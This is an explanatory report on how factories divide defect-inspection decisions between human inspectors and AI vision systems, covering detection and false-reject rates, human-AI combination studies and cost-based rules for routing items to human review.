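# Human oversight versus replacement in AI-assisted industrial quality control

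## What does a quality inspector decide, and what can AI decide instead?

Industrial quality control means checking products against a specification and correcting the production process when they fall short. Inspectors long did most of the checking by eye, and in many plants they still do. Cameras with fixed measuring rules took over part of it decades ago. Factories now add AI, mostly image models that learn from example pictures and can assess scratches, stains or solder joints that are hard to describe in a rule. Some of these systems only advise an inspector, some decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a person, and some reject parts without human supervision. People disagree about how much of the decision-making should stay with humans, and the answer depends first on what the decisions are.

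### One board on the line

On a printed circuit board assembly line, one machine prints solder paste onto the board, another places the components, and an oven melts the solder. The board then goes straight to automated optical inspection (AOI), where cameras photograph it. Roboflow's *Automated Optical Inspection AI*, a vendor's guide, lists the usual checks: solder joints, and whether each component is present, in the right place and the right way round.

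Software then searches the images for flaws. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe how this works in electronics production. Image processing measures features such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and compares the measurements with limits that a test engineer has set. Boards within the limits move to the next production step. The others go to a manual inspection station, where an operator rechecks them and very often finds nothing wrong. The trade calls this a false call, which is a false reject (a sound item that inspection rejects) that a person can still undo.

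Finding an irregularity is a different job from judging whether it matters. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that does the two separately. Bosch uses it in series production to inspect fuel injector needles. A fixture turns each needle through a full circle while two cameras take 18 pictures each. One image model marks possible defects near the tip, another looks for bent shafts, and a set of ten fixed rules then determines which of the marks near the tip count as defects. On most of the lower seat, where the needle closes the valve, a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels is acceptable. Around the sealing line the limit drops to 18 by 18, and only one such mark may appear. The system also rejects a needle if one picture shows more than five tolerable marks. The rules come from Bosch's existing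 written standards, with millimetres converted into pixels using a calibration target. In a test on 380 needles, applying the rules to the same model outputs cut the number of sound needles rejected from 159 to 30, and no defective needle passed with or without them. A good deal of an inspector's judgement can therefore be turned into code if someone has written it down.

The next decision is what to do with a rejected item, which quality engineers call its disposition. The operator may pass the board after all, send it for rework (resoldering a joint, say), scrap it, or hold the whole batch if the same flaw keeps turning up. Diverting a board into a reject bin is easy to automate, but choosing a repair or deciding to hold a batch is harder because it depends on costs, delivery dates and customers as well as the image. In the Vision Systems Design trade podcast *Balancing Autonomy and Human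 Oversight in Manufacturing AI*, Dijam Panigrahi of the software vendor GridRaster describes a similar division of work for aircraft, in which AI measures, locates and classifies the defects and a person verifies the result before a robot starts the repair.

The last step is to correct whatever caused the flaw. If the same pad is short of solder on every board, the fault probably lies in the printer, and inspecting more boards will not fix it. *AI-Powered AOI*, by the inspection-machine maker Koh Young, describes software that uses inspection measurements to continuously optimize printing and placement settings. Engineers call this closed-loop adjustment when the software makes the changes without waiting for approval. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) expect human work in quality control to move towards corrective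 action and the inspection criteria themselves.

### From picture to score to verdict

Two kinds of image model do most of the searching. The first learns from labelled pictures of defects and returns boxes, each with a defect type and a confidence between 0 and 1. (In testing its tip model, the Bosch project discarded boxes below 0.50.) The second learns only from sound parts, which is convenient because defects are rare, and measures how unusual a new picture is. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, use a well-known method of the second kind, PatchCore, and the arithmetic is short enough to follow. A neural network divides the picture into a grid of 28 by 28 patches and turns each patch into a list of 1,536 numbers describing its texture and shape. A memory bank holds such lists from sound parts. For each patch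 *p* of a new picture *x*, the software computes *d*(*p*), the average distance to the nine most similar entries in the bank. The defect score of the picture is the largest of these distances:

*s*(*x*) = max *d*(*p*)

One odd patch is therefore enough to raise the score of the whole image. The system labels the image defective if its score *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold τ. Abbas and colleagues set τ at the 90th percentile of the scores of defect-free training images, so by design the system wrongly labels about a tenth of those images defective.

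The factory has to choose the threshold τ, because the score does not determine it. A lower τ catches more defects but also rejects more sound parts. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective picture scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A buyer can learn very little from AUROC alone about how many defects will leave the plant. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.974 (1 is perfect) across all defect types in a production dataset. At a threshold meant to hold false rejects to 10%, it flagged 70.7% of the small point defects. That share ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which sound images Deng used to build and calibrate the detector.

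### Four outcomes

Each verdict on an item has one of four outcomes. The counts below come from the Bosch test with the acceptance rules switched on.

| | System rejects | System passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly defective | 104 (caught) | 0 (escapes) | 104 |
| Truly sound | 30 (false rejects) | 246 (correctly passed) | 276 |
| Total | 134 | 246 | 380 |

The detection rate is the share of defective items that the system rejects, here 104 / (104 + 0) = 100%. The false reject rate is the share of sound items that it rejects, here 30 / (30 + 246) = 10.9%. An escape is a defective item that passes. There were no escapes, but with only 104 defective needles, a system with a true escape rate of nearly 3% would still have none about one time in twenty.

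Both rates are calculated along the rows of the table, but an operator at the reject bin sees one column, the rejected needles. The share of these that are defective depends on defect prevalence, the share of all inspected needles that are defective. In the test, prevalence was 27%, and 104 of the 134 rejected needles were defective. If prevalence were 1%, the same system would reject all 10 defective needles in a batch of 1,000 and about 108 of the 990 sound ones, so more than nine in ten rejected needles would be sound.

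When defects are rare, overall accuracy is also nearly useless as a measure. About 99 in 100 of the AOI alarms that Pfab and Rothering studied were false calls, so their baseline, a dummy model that labelled every alarm false, was right 99.2% of the time but caught no defects.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which items are truly defective. Krishnaraj and Chopade relied on Bosch's established quality assessment for this, so their figures measure agreement with that assessment. On a running line, nobody normally knows whether the items that passed are actually free of defects.

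### Three arrangements of authority

The same manual inspection station can run in three ways. Suppose 1,000 AOI alarms reach it in a week and, as in Pfab and Rothering's data, about 10 flag real defects.

In advisory mode, a second AI model shows its verdict next to each image, and the operator decides all 1,000 cases. The model may make the operator faster or more accurate, but it cannot dismiss an alarm on its own.

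In exception review, the AI decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a person. Pfab and Rothering studied a gate of this type between the AOI machine and the operator. Their target was to remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting through at most 1% of the real defects. At exactly 40%, the gate would clear 396 of the 990 false calls and leave about 604 alarms for the operator. Coverage is the share of items that the AI settles by itself, about 40% here.

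In automatic mode, the model's verdict takes effect in all 1,000 cases. Boards go on to the next step, rework, or scrap without a person reviewing individual cases. People may still audit samples or maintain the model.

Even on a traditional line, the operator never sees the boards that the AOI machine passed, so the line already runs in automatic mode for those boards. The operator can correct false rejects but cannot catch escapes (defective boards that the machine passed), and may add more by clearing boards with real defects. If the machine flags 95 of 100 defective boards and the operator wrongly clears 5 of those, the line stops 90.

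Panigrahi uses a similar three-tier scheme and sorts tasks by the harm a missed defect would do. He would let a vision system decide alone about a torn aircraft seat, because the worst result is an unhappy passenger. For a missing rivet, he wants a person in the loop even if the system is right 99.9% of the time.

### Gathering, analysing, deciding, acting

Calling a station "automatic" describes only part of what happens there. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that a designer can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can be fully manual, fully automatic or somewhere in between. At one intermediate level, for instance, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

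At the circuit-board station, machines gather all the data and do most of the analysis. A person decides what to do with flagged boards, then a conveyor diverts the board and a person resolders the joint. Panigrahi's aircraft cabin is close to the reverse. A worker wearing a headset walks through to scan the seats, and the software could then decide alone. If inspection at two plants is described as "80% automated", the automated tasks may still be quite different.

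In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing, like this one, may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions often fail to match observed behaviour. The four functions are a good way to list who does what at a station, but a weaker guide to how well the person and machine will perform together.

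### The right to overrule and the means to do it

Job descriptions usually settle formal authority, the right to overrule the AI by replacing its verdict with one's own. Effective authority is having the time, information, skill and backing to use that right. An operator may have formal but not effective authority if, for example, they have five seconds per alarm, see a red box but not the limit that the part exceeded, and must explain every overrule to a shift manager who is short of boards. The model then makes the decisions in practice, even though the station officially runs in advisory mode.

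European data protection law faces the same gap. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), regulators hold that a token human review does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. That rule covers decisions about people, such as credit or benefits, and does not apply to inspecting solder joints, but the reasons reviewers stay passive apply more readily. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives two. Operators fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to be right, and they feel unqualified to challenge software that handles specialized data. When people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the legal literature calls the arrangement "quasi-automation".

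Overruling a verdict also doesn't change the model, so the same false alarm may recur. Abbas and colleagues note that quality engineers see a model's errors every day but cannot correct the model themselves, and that in regulated plants a correction can take weeks to months. In their alternative, the engineer labels a misjudged picture "normal" or "defect", and the software immediately edits the model's memory bank. In trials that started from ten defect-free samples, these corrections closed a median 66% of the performance gap to a fully trained model. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, which are error-free, so those made by real inspectors would probably close less of the gap.

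### What each side claims

Those who want to keep the inspector argue that people catch what a machine cannot, such as, in Panigrahi's discussion of aircraft, deviations absent from the past images a model learned from. Pfab and Rothering provide some evidence that this matters. Two of their models met both targets on average in ordinary testing, but on later data from the same production, average escape rates for real defects among the alarms rose to between 5% and 15%. They also note that the operator's findings provide the labels that would reveal such a decline, but the gate is meant to remove the need for those findings. Oppermann and colleagues worry that workers who rely on automation will gradually lose the ability to question its decisions or diagnose a fault. Their position paper draws on workshops and interviews with manufacturers and does not measure this loss.

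The opposing view is that the person adds cost and error. Siemens, which sells inspection software, describes operators worn down by constant false alarms on its product page *AOI False Call Reduction*, and offers AI that re-evaluates the alarms before they reach anyone. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) favour collaboration in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, but they list fatigue and distraction among human weaknesses and consistent decisions among the strengths of machines. They also cite research in which people valued a machine's advice but hesitated to give up the final decision, which suggests that some of the attachment to human review has little to do with accuracy. Human review can also be slower. The Bosch system took 27.3% less time per needle than manual inspection, and Panigrahi concedes that human reviewers have become the bottleneck in many systems.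 Combining people and AI does not automatically work better than using either alone, and the EDPS warns that a badly designed combination can join human slowness to machine inflexibility.

The choice between oversight and replacement depends largely on whether the inspector and the machine miss the same defective items, which a plant can measure. A second check can prevent escapes if they miss different items and the inspector sees the items the machine would have passed. If they miss the same items, the second check adds wage costs without catching more defects.

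## How well do people and machines find defects, alone and together?

The first measure is how many defects people and AI each miss when working alone. Researchers have measured how well human inspectors find defects since the early twentieth century. The evidence on AI is newer and comes mostly from public image collections. Few experiments have tested people and AI together on real parts.

### Inspectors working alone

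The usual rule of thumb is that an inspector finds about 80% of defects. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a review by See, Drury and colleagues, cites a 1975 book chapter by Drury and Fox for error rates of 20% to 30% in most inspection tasks. If every error were a missed defect, the detection rate would be 70% to 80%, but an error rate can also include false rejects. The review gives an error rate of about one in a thousand for the simplest accept-or-reject tasks. It cites a detection rate of only around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye makes surface cracks visible.

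In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See tested 82 inspectors at US nuclear weapons sites, who examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80% that See cites. But they also rejected 35% of the good parts, an error that the detection rate doesn't measure.

Another of See's methods was to send parts to a second inspector when the first had little confidence in the verdict. Preliminary results looked promising, but the method proved neither effective nor efficient, so inspectors' doubts were apparently a poor guide to which parts needed another look. Slides from the project, See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), report that inspectors took about a minute to examine each test piece, a small foil tab, and that early results ranged from roughly 10% accuracy on some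 defect types to 90% on others. The slides also summarize earlier research in which no defect was found by every inspector.

Results from other industries vary just as much. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021) lists 52% for highway bridges, 67% for piston rings, 76% for acoustical tiles, and 57% to 98% for landing gear parts checked with magnetic particles. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The 75% listed for nuclear weapons parts appears to be the average of two results from See's experiment, the 85% of defective parts rejected and the 65% of good parts passed. The lowest entry, 42% for aircraft cargo bays, seems to be what novices scored after a training course, up from 14% before it.

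Aust and colleagues showed 50 employees of an engine repair shop pictures of 12 compressor blades, each blade photographed once dirty and once clean. Accuracy was 86.8% on clean blades and 66.8% on dirty ones. Expertise made no significant difference, although the group ranged from full-time inspectors to assembly workers. In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection*, experts on a simulated patrol with a two-minute limit found more defects than novices, but still only about 19% to 41% of the total. To know its inspectors' detection rate, a plant therefore has to measure it on its own parts, under its own lighting and time pressure.

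### Long shifts and rare defects

Attention is thought to fade during long inspection sessions. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about half an hour. The psychologist Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also dropped after 30 minutes. Laboratory studies have since found the same decline in many tasks, including simulated assembly line inspection.

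There is much less evidence from real work, and it is less discouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the decline, only four of them in real working conditions. They then analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. Over 200 consecutive cases without a proper break, the share of cancers found did not fall. The share of women called back for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because the experts raised fewer false alarms. But these experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. Inspectors beside a conveyor often control neither, which makes their job more like watching Mackworth's clock. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection.

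The effect of rare defects is better established. Psychologists say people miss a target either because they cannot tell it from its surroundings or because they demand too much evidence before reporting it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets that were either rare (present in 1% to 30% of images) or common (40% to 60%). With rare targets, people became far more reluctant to report one (Hedges' *g* = −1.80, a gap of 1.8 standard deviations between the averages), while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Low prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from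 50% to 1%.

Professionals also show the effect. Its size is less certain, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results, which may reflect publication bias. The cause is also open to dispute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. If they are right, telling inspectors to reject more readily will not help much, because inspectors miss defects when they are not paying attention.

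Most published inspection tests probably overstate how well inspectors find defects for this reason. Two thirds of the blades that Aust and colleagues photographed were defective, whereas on many production lines the share is below 1%. The shift may be smaller in factories than in some experiments, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they were right, and factory inspectors rarely get such feedback. Drury considers human detection ineffective at one defect per million parts, and recommends monitoring the process for changes that make defects more likely.

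### Machines on benchmarks and on real parts

Developers mostly compare AI detectors on shared image collections, of which MVTec AD and VisA are the best known. The leading methods now score close to the maximum on both. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) cites AUROC scores of up to 99.9%, and *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) notes that the top models often differ by less than one percentage point. Real defective parts are hard to collect in a factory, so these collections contain few of them. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) compares its own tests with three earlier benchmarks and surveys, two of which had no real-world product classes. The third had 10 out of 52.

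Scores are much lower on harder images. *SPARC* (2026) cites results for PatchCore, the memory-bank method described earlier, on a measure of how completely it outlines each defect. PatchCore scored 92.7% on the original MVTec AD collection and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, whose test images include lighting that was absent from the training images. MVTec AD 2 also has different products and more difficult defects, so changed lighting explains only part of the gap.

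*Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of changed imaging by testing four memory-bank detectors on a dataset that shows real objects under controlled changes of conditions. In the conditions where a detector lost at least 5 points of AUROC, its average loss was between 19.9 and 45.2 points, depending on the detector. Since an AUROC of 50 is no better than chance, a loss of 45.2 points would leave even a perfect detector close to guessing.

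Most of this damage turned out to be easy to repair. Cao and colleagues rebuilt the memory from 16 pictures of sound parts taken under the new conditions and left the neural network alone. Call the AUROC before the change *A*ₛ, after the change *A*ₜ, and after the rebuild *A*ᵣ. The share of the loss recovered is

φ = (*A*ᵣ − *A*ₜ) / (*A*ₛ − *A*ₜ)

After the detectors' stored examples of normal parts were replaced with new ones, the median share of lost performance recovered (φ) was at least 0.93 for every detector. At that rate, a detector that had fallen from 95 to 65 points would return to about 93. The network could still distinguish defects, but its old examples didn't match the new lighting, so it treated the change in lighting as a flaw. The repair requires someone to notice the change and confirm that the new example parts are sound.

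Operators will usually notice drift of this kind, because it fills the reject bin with good parts. If someone then raises the threshold to stop the false rejects, defects will slip through. Drift can also increase escapes directly, as it did in Pfab and Rothering's electronics data, and nobody at the station sees those. Standard tests predict both problems poorly. According to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), existing datasets simulate sudden jumps, while real products change gradually in appearance as tools wear, material batches vary, and temperature and lighting shift. *InCLAD* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that must keep adapting, acknowledges that public datasets only partly reflect the variability of real lines.

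*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports one of the few recent tests on real production parts. The test used 19 models and 1,224 pictures of small, reflective metal parts, 94 of them defective, in three groups with different colouring. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of defects that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model. The best model scored 0.771 on all the pictures when averaged over the good and defective classes, and 0.680 on the defective class alone. Results varied a lot between groups. CFlow scored 0.863 on one group and 0.170 on another, and PatchCore ranged from 0.820 to 0.500. No model did well on all three groups, though individual scores are uncertain because the test sets were small (one had only 10 defective parts).

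The team suspected that some of the training pictures labelled "good" were part of the problem. They removed every "good" picture that at least six models had flagged as abnormal, then retrained the models. The strongest model improved from 0.861 to 0.956 on one group, while another model fell from 0.686 to 0.360. Nobody relabelled the suspicious pictures, so it is unclear how many showed real defects. If some did, the models had learned to treat defects that an inspector missed as normal, and would probably miss the same defects.

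Near-perfect accuracy figures from working factories may not measure defect detection. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports accuracy "approaching 100%" under stable lighting on an appliance line. The figure appears under the heading of defect detection, but it measures how well the software recognizes and tracks appliance hoods on the conveyor. The paper's more useful results are that checks took 61 seconds per unit instead of 82 and that operators looked at the component 82% less often. That drop in looking could be a relief for operators or an early sign of complacency.

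### What the decision rule does to the result

Two checkers with known detection rates can produce very different results depending on which of them may reject or release a part. Suppose a plant makes 100,000 parts, of which 500 are defective. A machine finds 95% of the defects, so it catches 475 and misses 25. An inspector working alone finds 80%. For simplicity, suppose each rejects 2% of sound parts.

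| Decision rule | Parts the person inspects | Escapes | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 25 | 1,990 |
| Person alone | 100,000 | 100 | 1,990 |
| Either may reject, and their errors are independent | 100,000 | 5 | 3,940 |
| Either may reject, but the person catches only a fifth of the machine's misses | 100,000 | 20 | 3,940 |
| Person reviews only the machine's rejects | 2,465 | 49 | 199 |

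If either may reject, the person gets a chance to catch the 25 defects that the machine missed. With independent errors, the person finds 80% of them, and 5 escape. In general, if the machine's detection rate is *m* and the person catches a share *k* of its misses, the pair's detection rate is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*k*

This formula does not include the person's overall detection rate. An inspector who finds 80% of 500 defects could find 395 of the 475 that the machine also catches but only 5 of the 25 it misses, so 20 defects would escape.

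False rejects go up under this rule because each checker adds its own. The machine passes 97,510 sound parts, and the person rejects 2% of those, or about 1,950. The increase would be smaller if both tended to reject the same sound parts. For each extra defect caught, 1,950 extra false rejects works out to 98 if errors are independent, and 390 if the person catches only a fifth of the machine's misses. At ten seconds a part, the second inspection also takes about 278 hours. Inspectors as strict as those in See's experiment, who rejected 35% of good parts, would reject about 34,000 of the sound parts the machine passed.

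Letting the person review only the machine's rejects has the opposite effect. If the person wrongly releases 5% of the 475 defective parts in the bin, about 24 escape in addition to the 25 that the machine passed. The pair's detection rate is *m*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of true defects wrongly released, so it can never exceed *m*, the machine's own rate. However, the review reduces false rejects. If the person correctly releases 90% of the 1,990 sound parts in the bin, only 199 remain. The plant saves about 75 good parts for each additional escape, which is acceptable for plastic clips but not for brake parts.

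The rarity of defects makes the comparison harder still. People find defects most easily in the machine's reject bin, where 19% of the parts are defective, which is common enough to keep a person alert. But the machine has already caught those defects. Among the parts it passed, only about one in 3,900 is defective. Most of the rare-target experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled used rates of 2% to 5%, so an inspector who searched only the passed parts would face far rarer targets than almost anyone in those studies. This inspector would probably find fewer than the assumed 80% of defects.

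### Experiments on people and AI together

The arithmetic also assumes that the machine does not influence the person's judgment of each part. That is unlikely in advisory mode, which many experiments have studied. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined on the same task. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, with participants ranging from doctors to students.

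On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A plant that gives its inspectors AI advice can therefore make fewer errors than before, but still more than the AI would have made alone.

The average covers two opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one project that shared the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The researchers suggest that people who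 are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are poor at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

When the task was to choose among fixed options, as inspectors do, combining people and AI produced losses on average (*g* = −0.27). Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference. For the plant above, with a machine at 95% and an inspector at 80%, these results count against giving the inspector the final word on every part. They do not count against letting either one reject a part. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, whereas under this rule the inspector can add rejections but cannot cancel the machine's.

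Results vary widely between experiments, and a finding about general accuracy may not apply to a line where one part in 200 is defective. The comparisons from inspection itself are few and old. See and colleagues cite two studies that predate today's image models by decades. In a 1983 study of jet engine bearings, neither unaided people nor full automation was effective. In a 1993 study, combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any one of them.

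The pessimistic average may not apply where people can learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most gave people little chance to do so. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

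Inspectors who work with the same system for months have far more opportunity to learn than someone who sees 30 cases, if they find out about their mistakes. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning, and an inspector may hear about a missed defect weeks later or never. Feedback could also hurt performance, since in the search experiments item-by-item feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Nobody seems to have tested which effect would be stronger on a production line.

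People and AI can be combined without asking the person to weigh the AI's advice. One way is to have software statistically merge judgements that the person and the AI made independently, and Berger and colleagues note that gains from this are well documented. Another is to give each of them different parts of the task from the start. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this. The average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

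## How does a system choose which items a person reviews?

People and AI can also divide the work item by item. In exception review, the AI decides clear cases alone and a person reviews the rest, so the result depends on which cases count as clear. Some systems send a person every item on which the model's confidence falls below a fixed cut-off, such as 90%. A more careful rule compares what each possible decision would cost.

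### The cheapest of three actions

For each item, the model estimates the probability that it is defective. The software then calculates the expected cost of accepting the item, rejecting it or having a person review it, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The idea goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for a machine that can leave a pattern unclassified. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarizes the rule as abstaining when the expected cost of the best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. Machine learning papers often call abstaining "rejecting", which does not mean rejecting a part.

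Suppose a missed defect costs a plant 200 euros, a false reject 10 and a review 1. If an item has probability *p* of being defective, accepting it costs 200*p* on average and rejecting it costs 10(1 − *p*). A review always costs 1 if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when 200*p* < 1, so the system accepts items below *p* = 0.5%. Rejecting is cheaper than reviewing when 10(1 − *p*) < 1, so it rejects items above *p* = 90%. A person reviews everything in between. Even an item with a 2% chance of being defective goes to the reviewer, because accepting it would cost 4 euros on average.

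### What reviewer errors do to the rule

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the plant pays for those too. If the reviewer misses a share *a* of defective items and falsely rejects a share *b* of sound ones, a review costs on average

1 + 200*ap* + 10*b*(1 − *p*)

With *a* = 20% and *b* = 5%, reviewing costs 1.5 + 39.5*p*. Accepting is now cheaper than reviewing when 200*p* < 1.5 + 39.5*p*, which means *p* is below 1.5 / 160.5 = 0.93%. Rejecting is cheaper than reviewing when 10(1 − *p*) < 1.5 + 39.5*p*, which means *p* is above 8.5 / 49.5 = 17.2%.

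| Reviewer | Accept below | Reject above |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Perfect | 0.5% | 90% |
| Misses 20%, falsely rejects 5% | 0.9% | 17% |
| Misses 15%, falsely rejects 35% | 2.6% | 15% |

The upper limit falls so far because a miss costs twenty times as much as a false reject. At *p* = 50%, rejecting the item costs 5 euros on average. A perfect review would cost 1 euro, but this reviewer would pass a fifth of the defective items at 200 euros each, which raises the average cost of a review to 21.25 euros. The lower limit hardly moves because the reviewer has few defects to miss there.

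Above a 17% probability of a defect, the plant does best to reject items without human review, even though about five in six items at that limit are sound. That may be acceptable for a cheap clip. If scrapping a sound part costs 150 euros instead of 10, the upper limit rises and the person reviews many more items.

The last row of the table uses the error rates of the inspectors in See's experiment, and even those inspectors are worth consulting on some items. With these costs, review is worthwhile for at least some values of *p* as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than about 0.9. They add up to 1 for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

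Review can lose money if the rule ignores the reviewer's mistakes. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested review rules on 15 public datasets, including data on credit defaults and truck failures, with a miss costing ten times as much as a false alarm. Under their standard settings, review saved money only when the reviewer erred in fewer than 18% of cases. Their rule sends the same ambiguous items to a person regardless of that person's accuracy, whereas the rule above sends fewer items to a less accurate reviewer.

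### Calibrated probabilities

The cost rule needs *p* to be calibrated, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often defects occur. For example, about 20 of every 1,000 items it scores at 2% should be defective. PatchCore's defect score is a distance, so a plant would have to convert it to a probability first. Neural networks report probabilities, but these may be too high or too low. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

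When a model's confidence scores are lower than its actual accuracy, a system that relies on them sends reviewers too many items. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a model to recognize six types of defect on steel surfaces, and it named the right type in 268 of 270 test pictures. Their system sent the 237 pictures with confidence below 0.90 to a person. The model was right on all 223 of those with confidence between 0.60 and 0.90, although its confidence in them averaged only about 80%. Both errors were among the 14 pictures below 0.60. A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught both with 14 reviews instead of 237, but nobody could have known that before the test.

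Probabilities are also too high when defects are rarer on the line than in the training pictures. Suppose half the training pictures show defects but only 1% of parts on the line are defective. A picture that fits defective and good parts equally well gets a score of 50%, but the true probability on the line is 1%. The system would reject the part based on the uncorrected score, although the part belongs just inside the review band.

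Correcting the scores requires pictures of defective products, and Megahed and Chen (2026) note in *Beyond CLIP* that even 50 can be hard to collect where production goes well. They propose a way to calibrate models that learn from only a few pictures, and they test their methods in five manufacturing case studies.

A model that gave every item the same defect probability *p*, equal to the overall defect rate, would be calibrated on average but useless for choosing which items to review. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration relative to groups of cases. The finer the groups within which the probabilities hold, the more useful the model.

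Singh and colleagues show that a target averaged over all items can hide missed failures when failures are rare. They used conformal prediction, a method that returns every label that remains plausible for an item, with a threshold set so that the true label is included for, say, 90% of items. One of their datasets holds 76,000 records from Scania trucks, 1.7% of them with a failed air pressure component. A model can meet the 90% target on this dataset by including the correct label for enough of the sound trucks, and their model included the label "failure" for only 0.8% of the real failures. With a separate threshold for each class, that share rose to 89.8%. The system then sends a technician every case in which both labels remain plausible or neither does. In the basic version of the cost model, which assumes the technician is always right, this approach cut expected breakdown costs by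 65.3% compared with the best single threshold.

### More doubtful items than reviewers

A plant may also have too few reviewers for the items the rule sends them. One reviewer who takes ten seconds per item can check 360 an hour. If a line makes 10,000 parts an hour and the AI has a coverage of 95%, 500 parts an hour go to review, and the queue grows by 140 an hour.

The plant should then keep the reviews that save the most money. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets a lower and an upper threshold to keep the number of reviews within a fixed budget. If all errors matter equally, the most valuable items to review are those closest to *p* = 50%, where the model is most likely to be wrong. The paper's simulations, which assume calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer, show that additional reviews eventually add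 very little.

With unequal costs, as at the plant above, a check by the reviewer who misses 20% saves the most at *p* = 4.8%, where accepting and rejecting cost the same. A review there saves about 6 euros, compared with 10 cents at *p* = 1%. An overloaded plant can therefore stop reviewing items at the edges of the band and lose little money. It can do this by entering a higher price per review until the staff can handle the number of items sent to them. Raising the price from 1 euro to 3 narrows the band to between 2.2% and 13%. Narrowing the band is probably safer than asking reviewers to work faster, which may raise their error rates.

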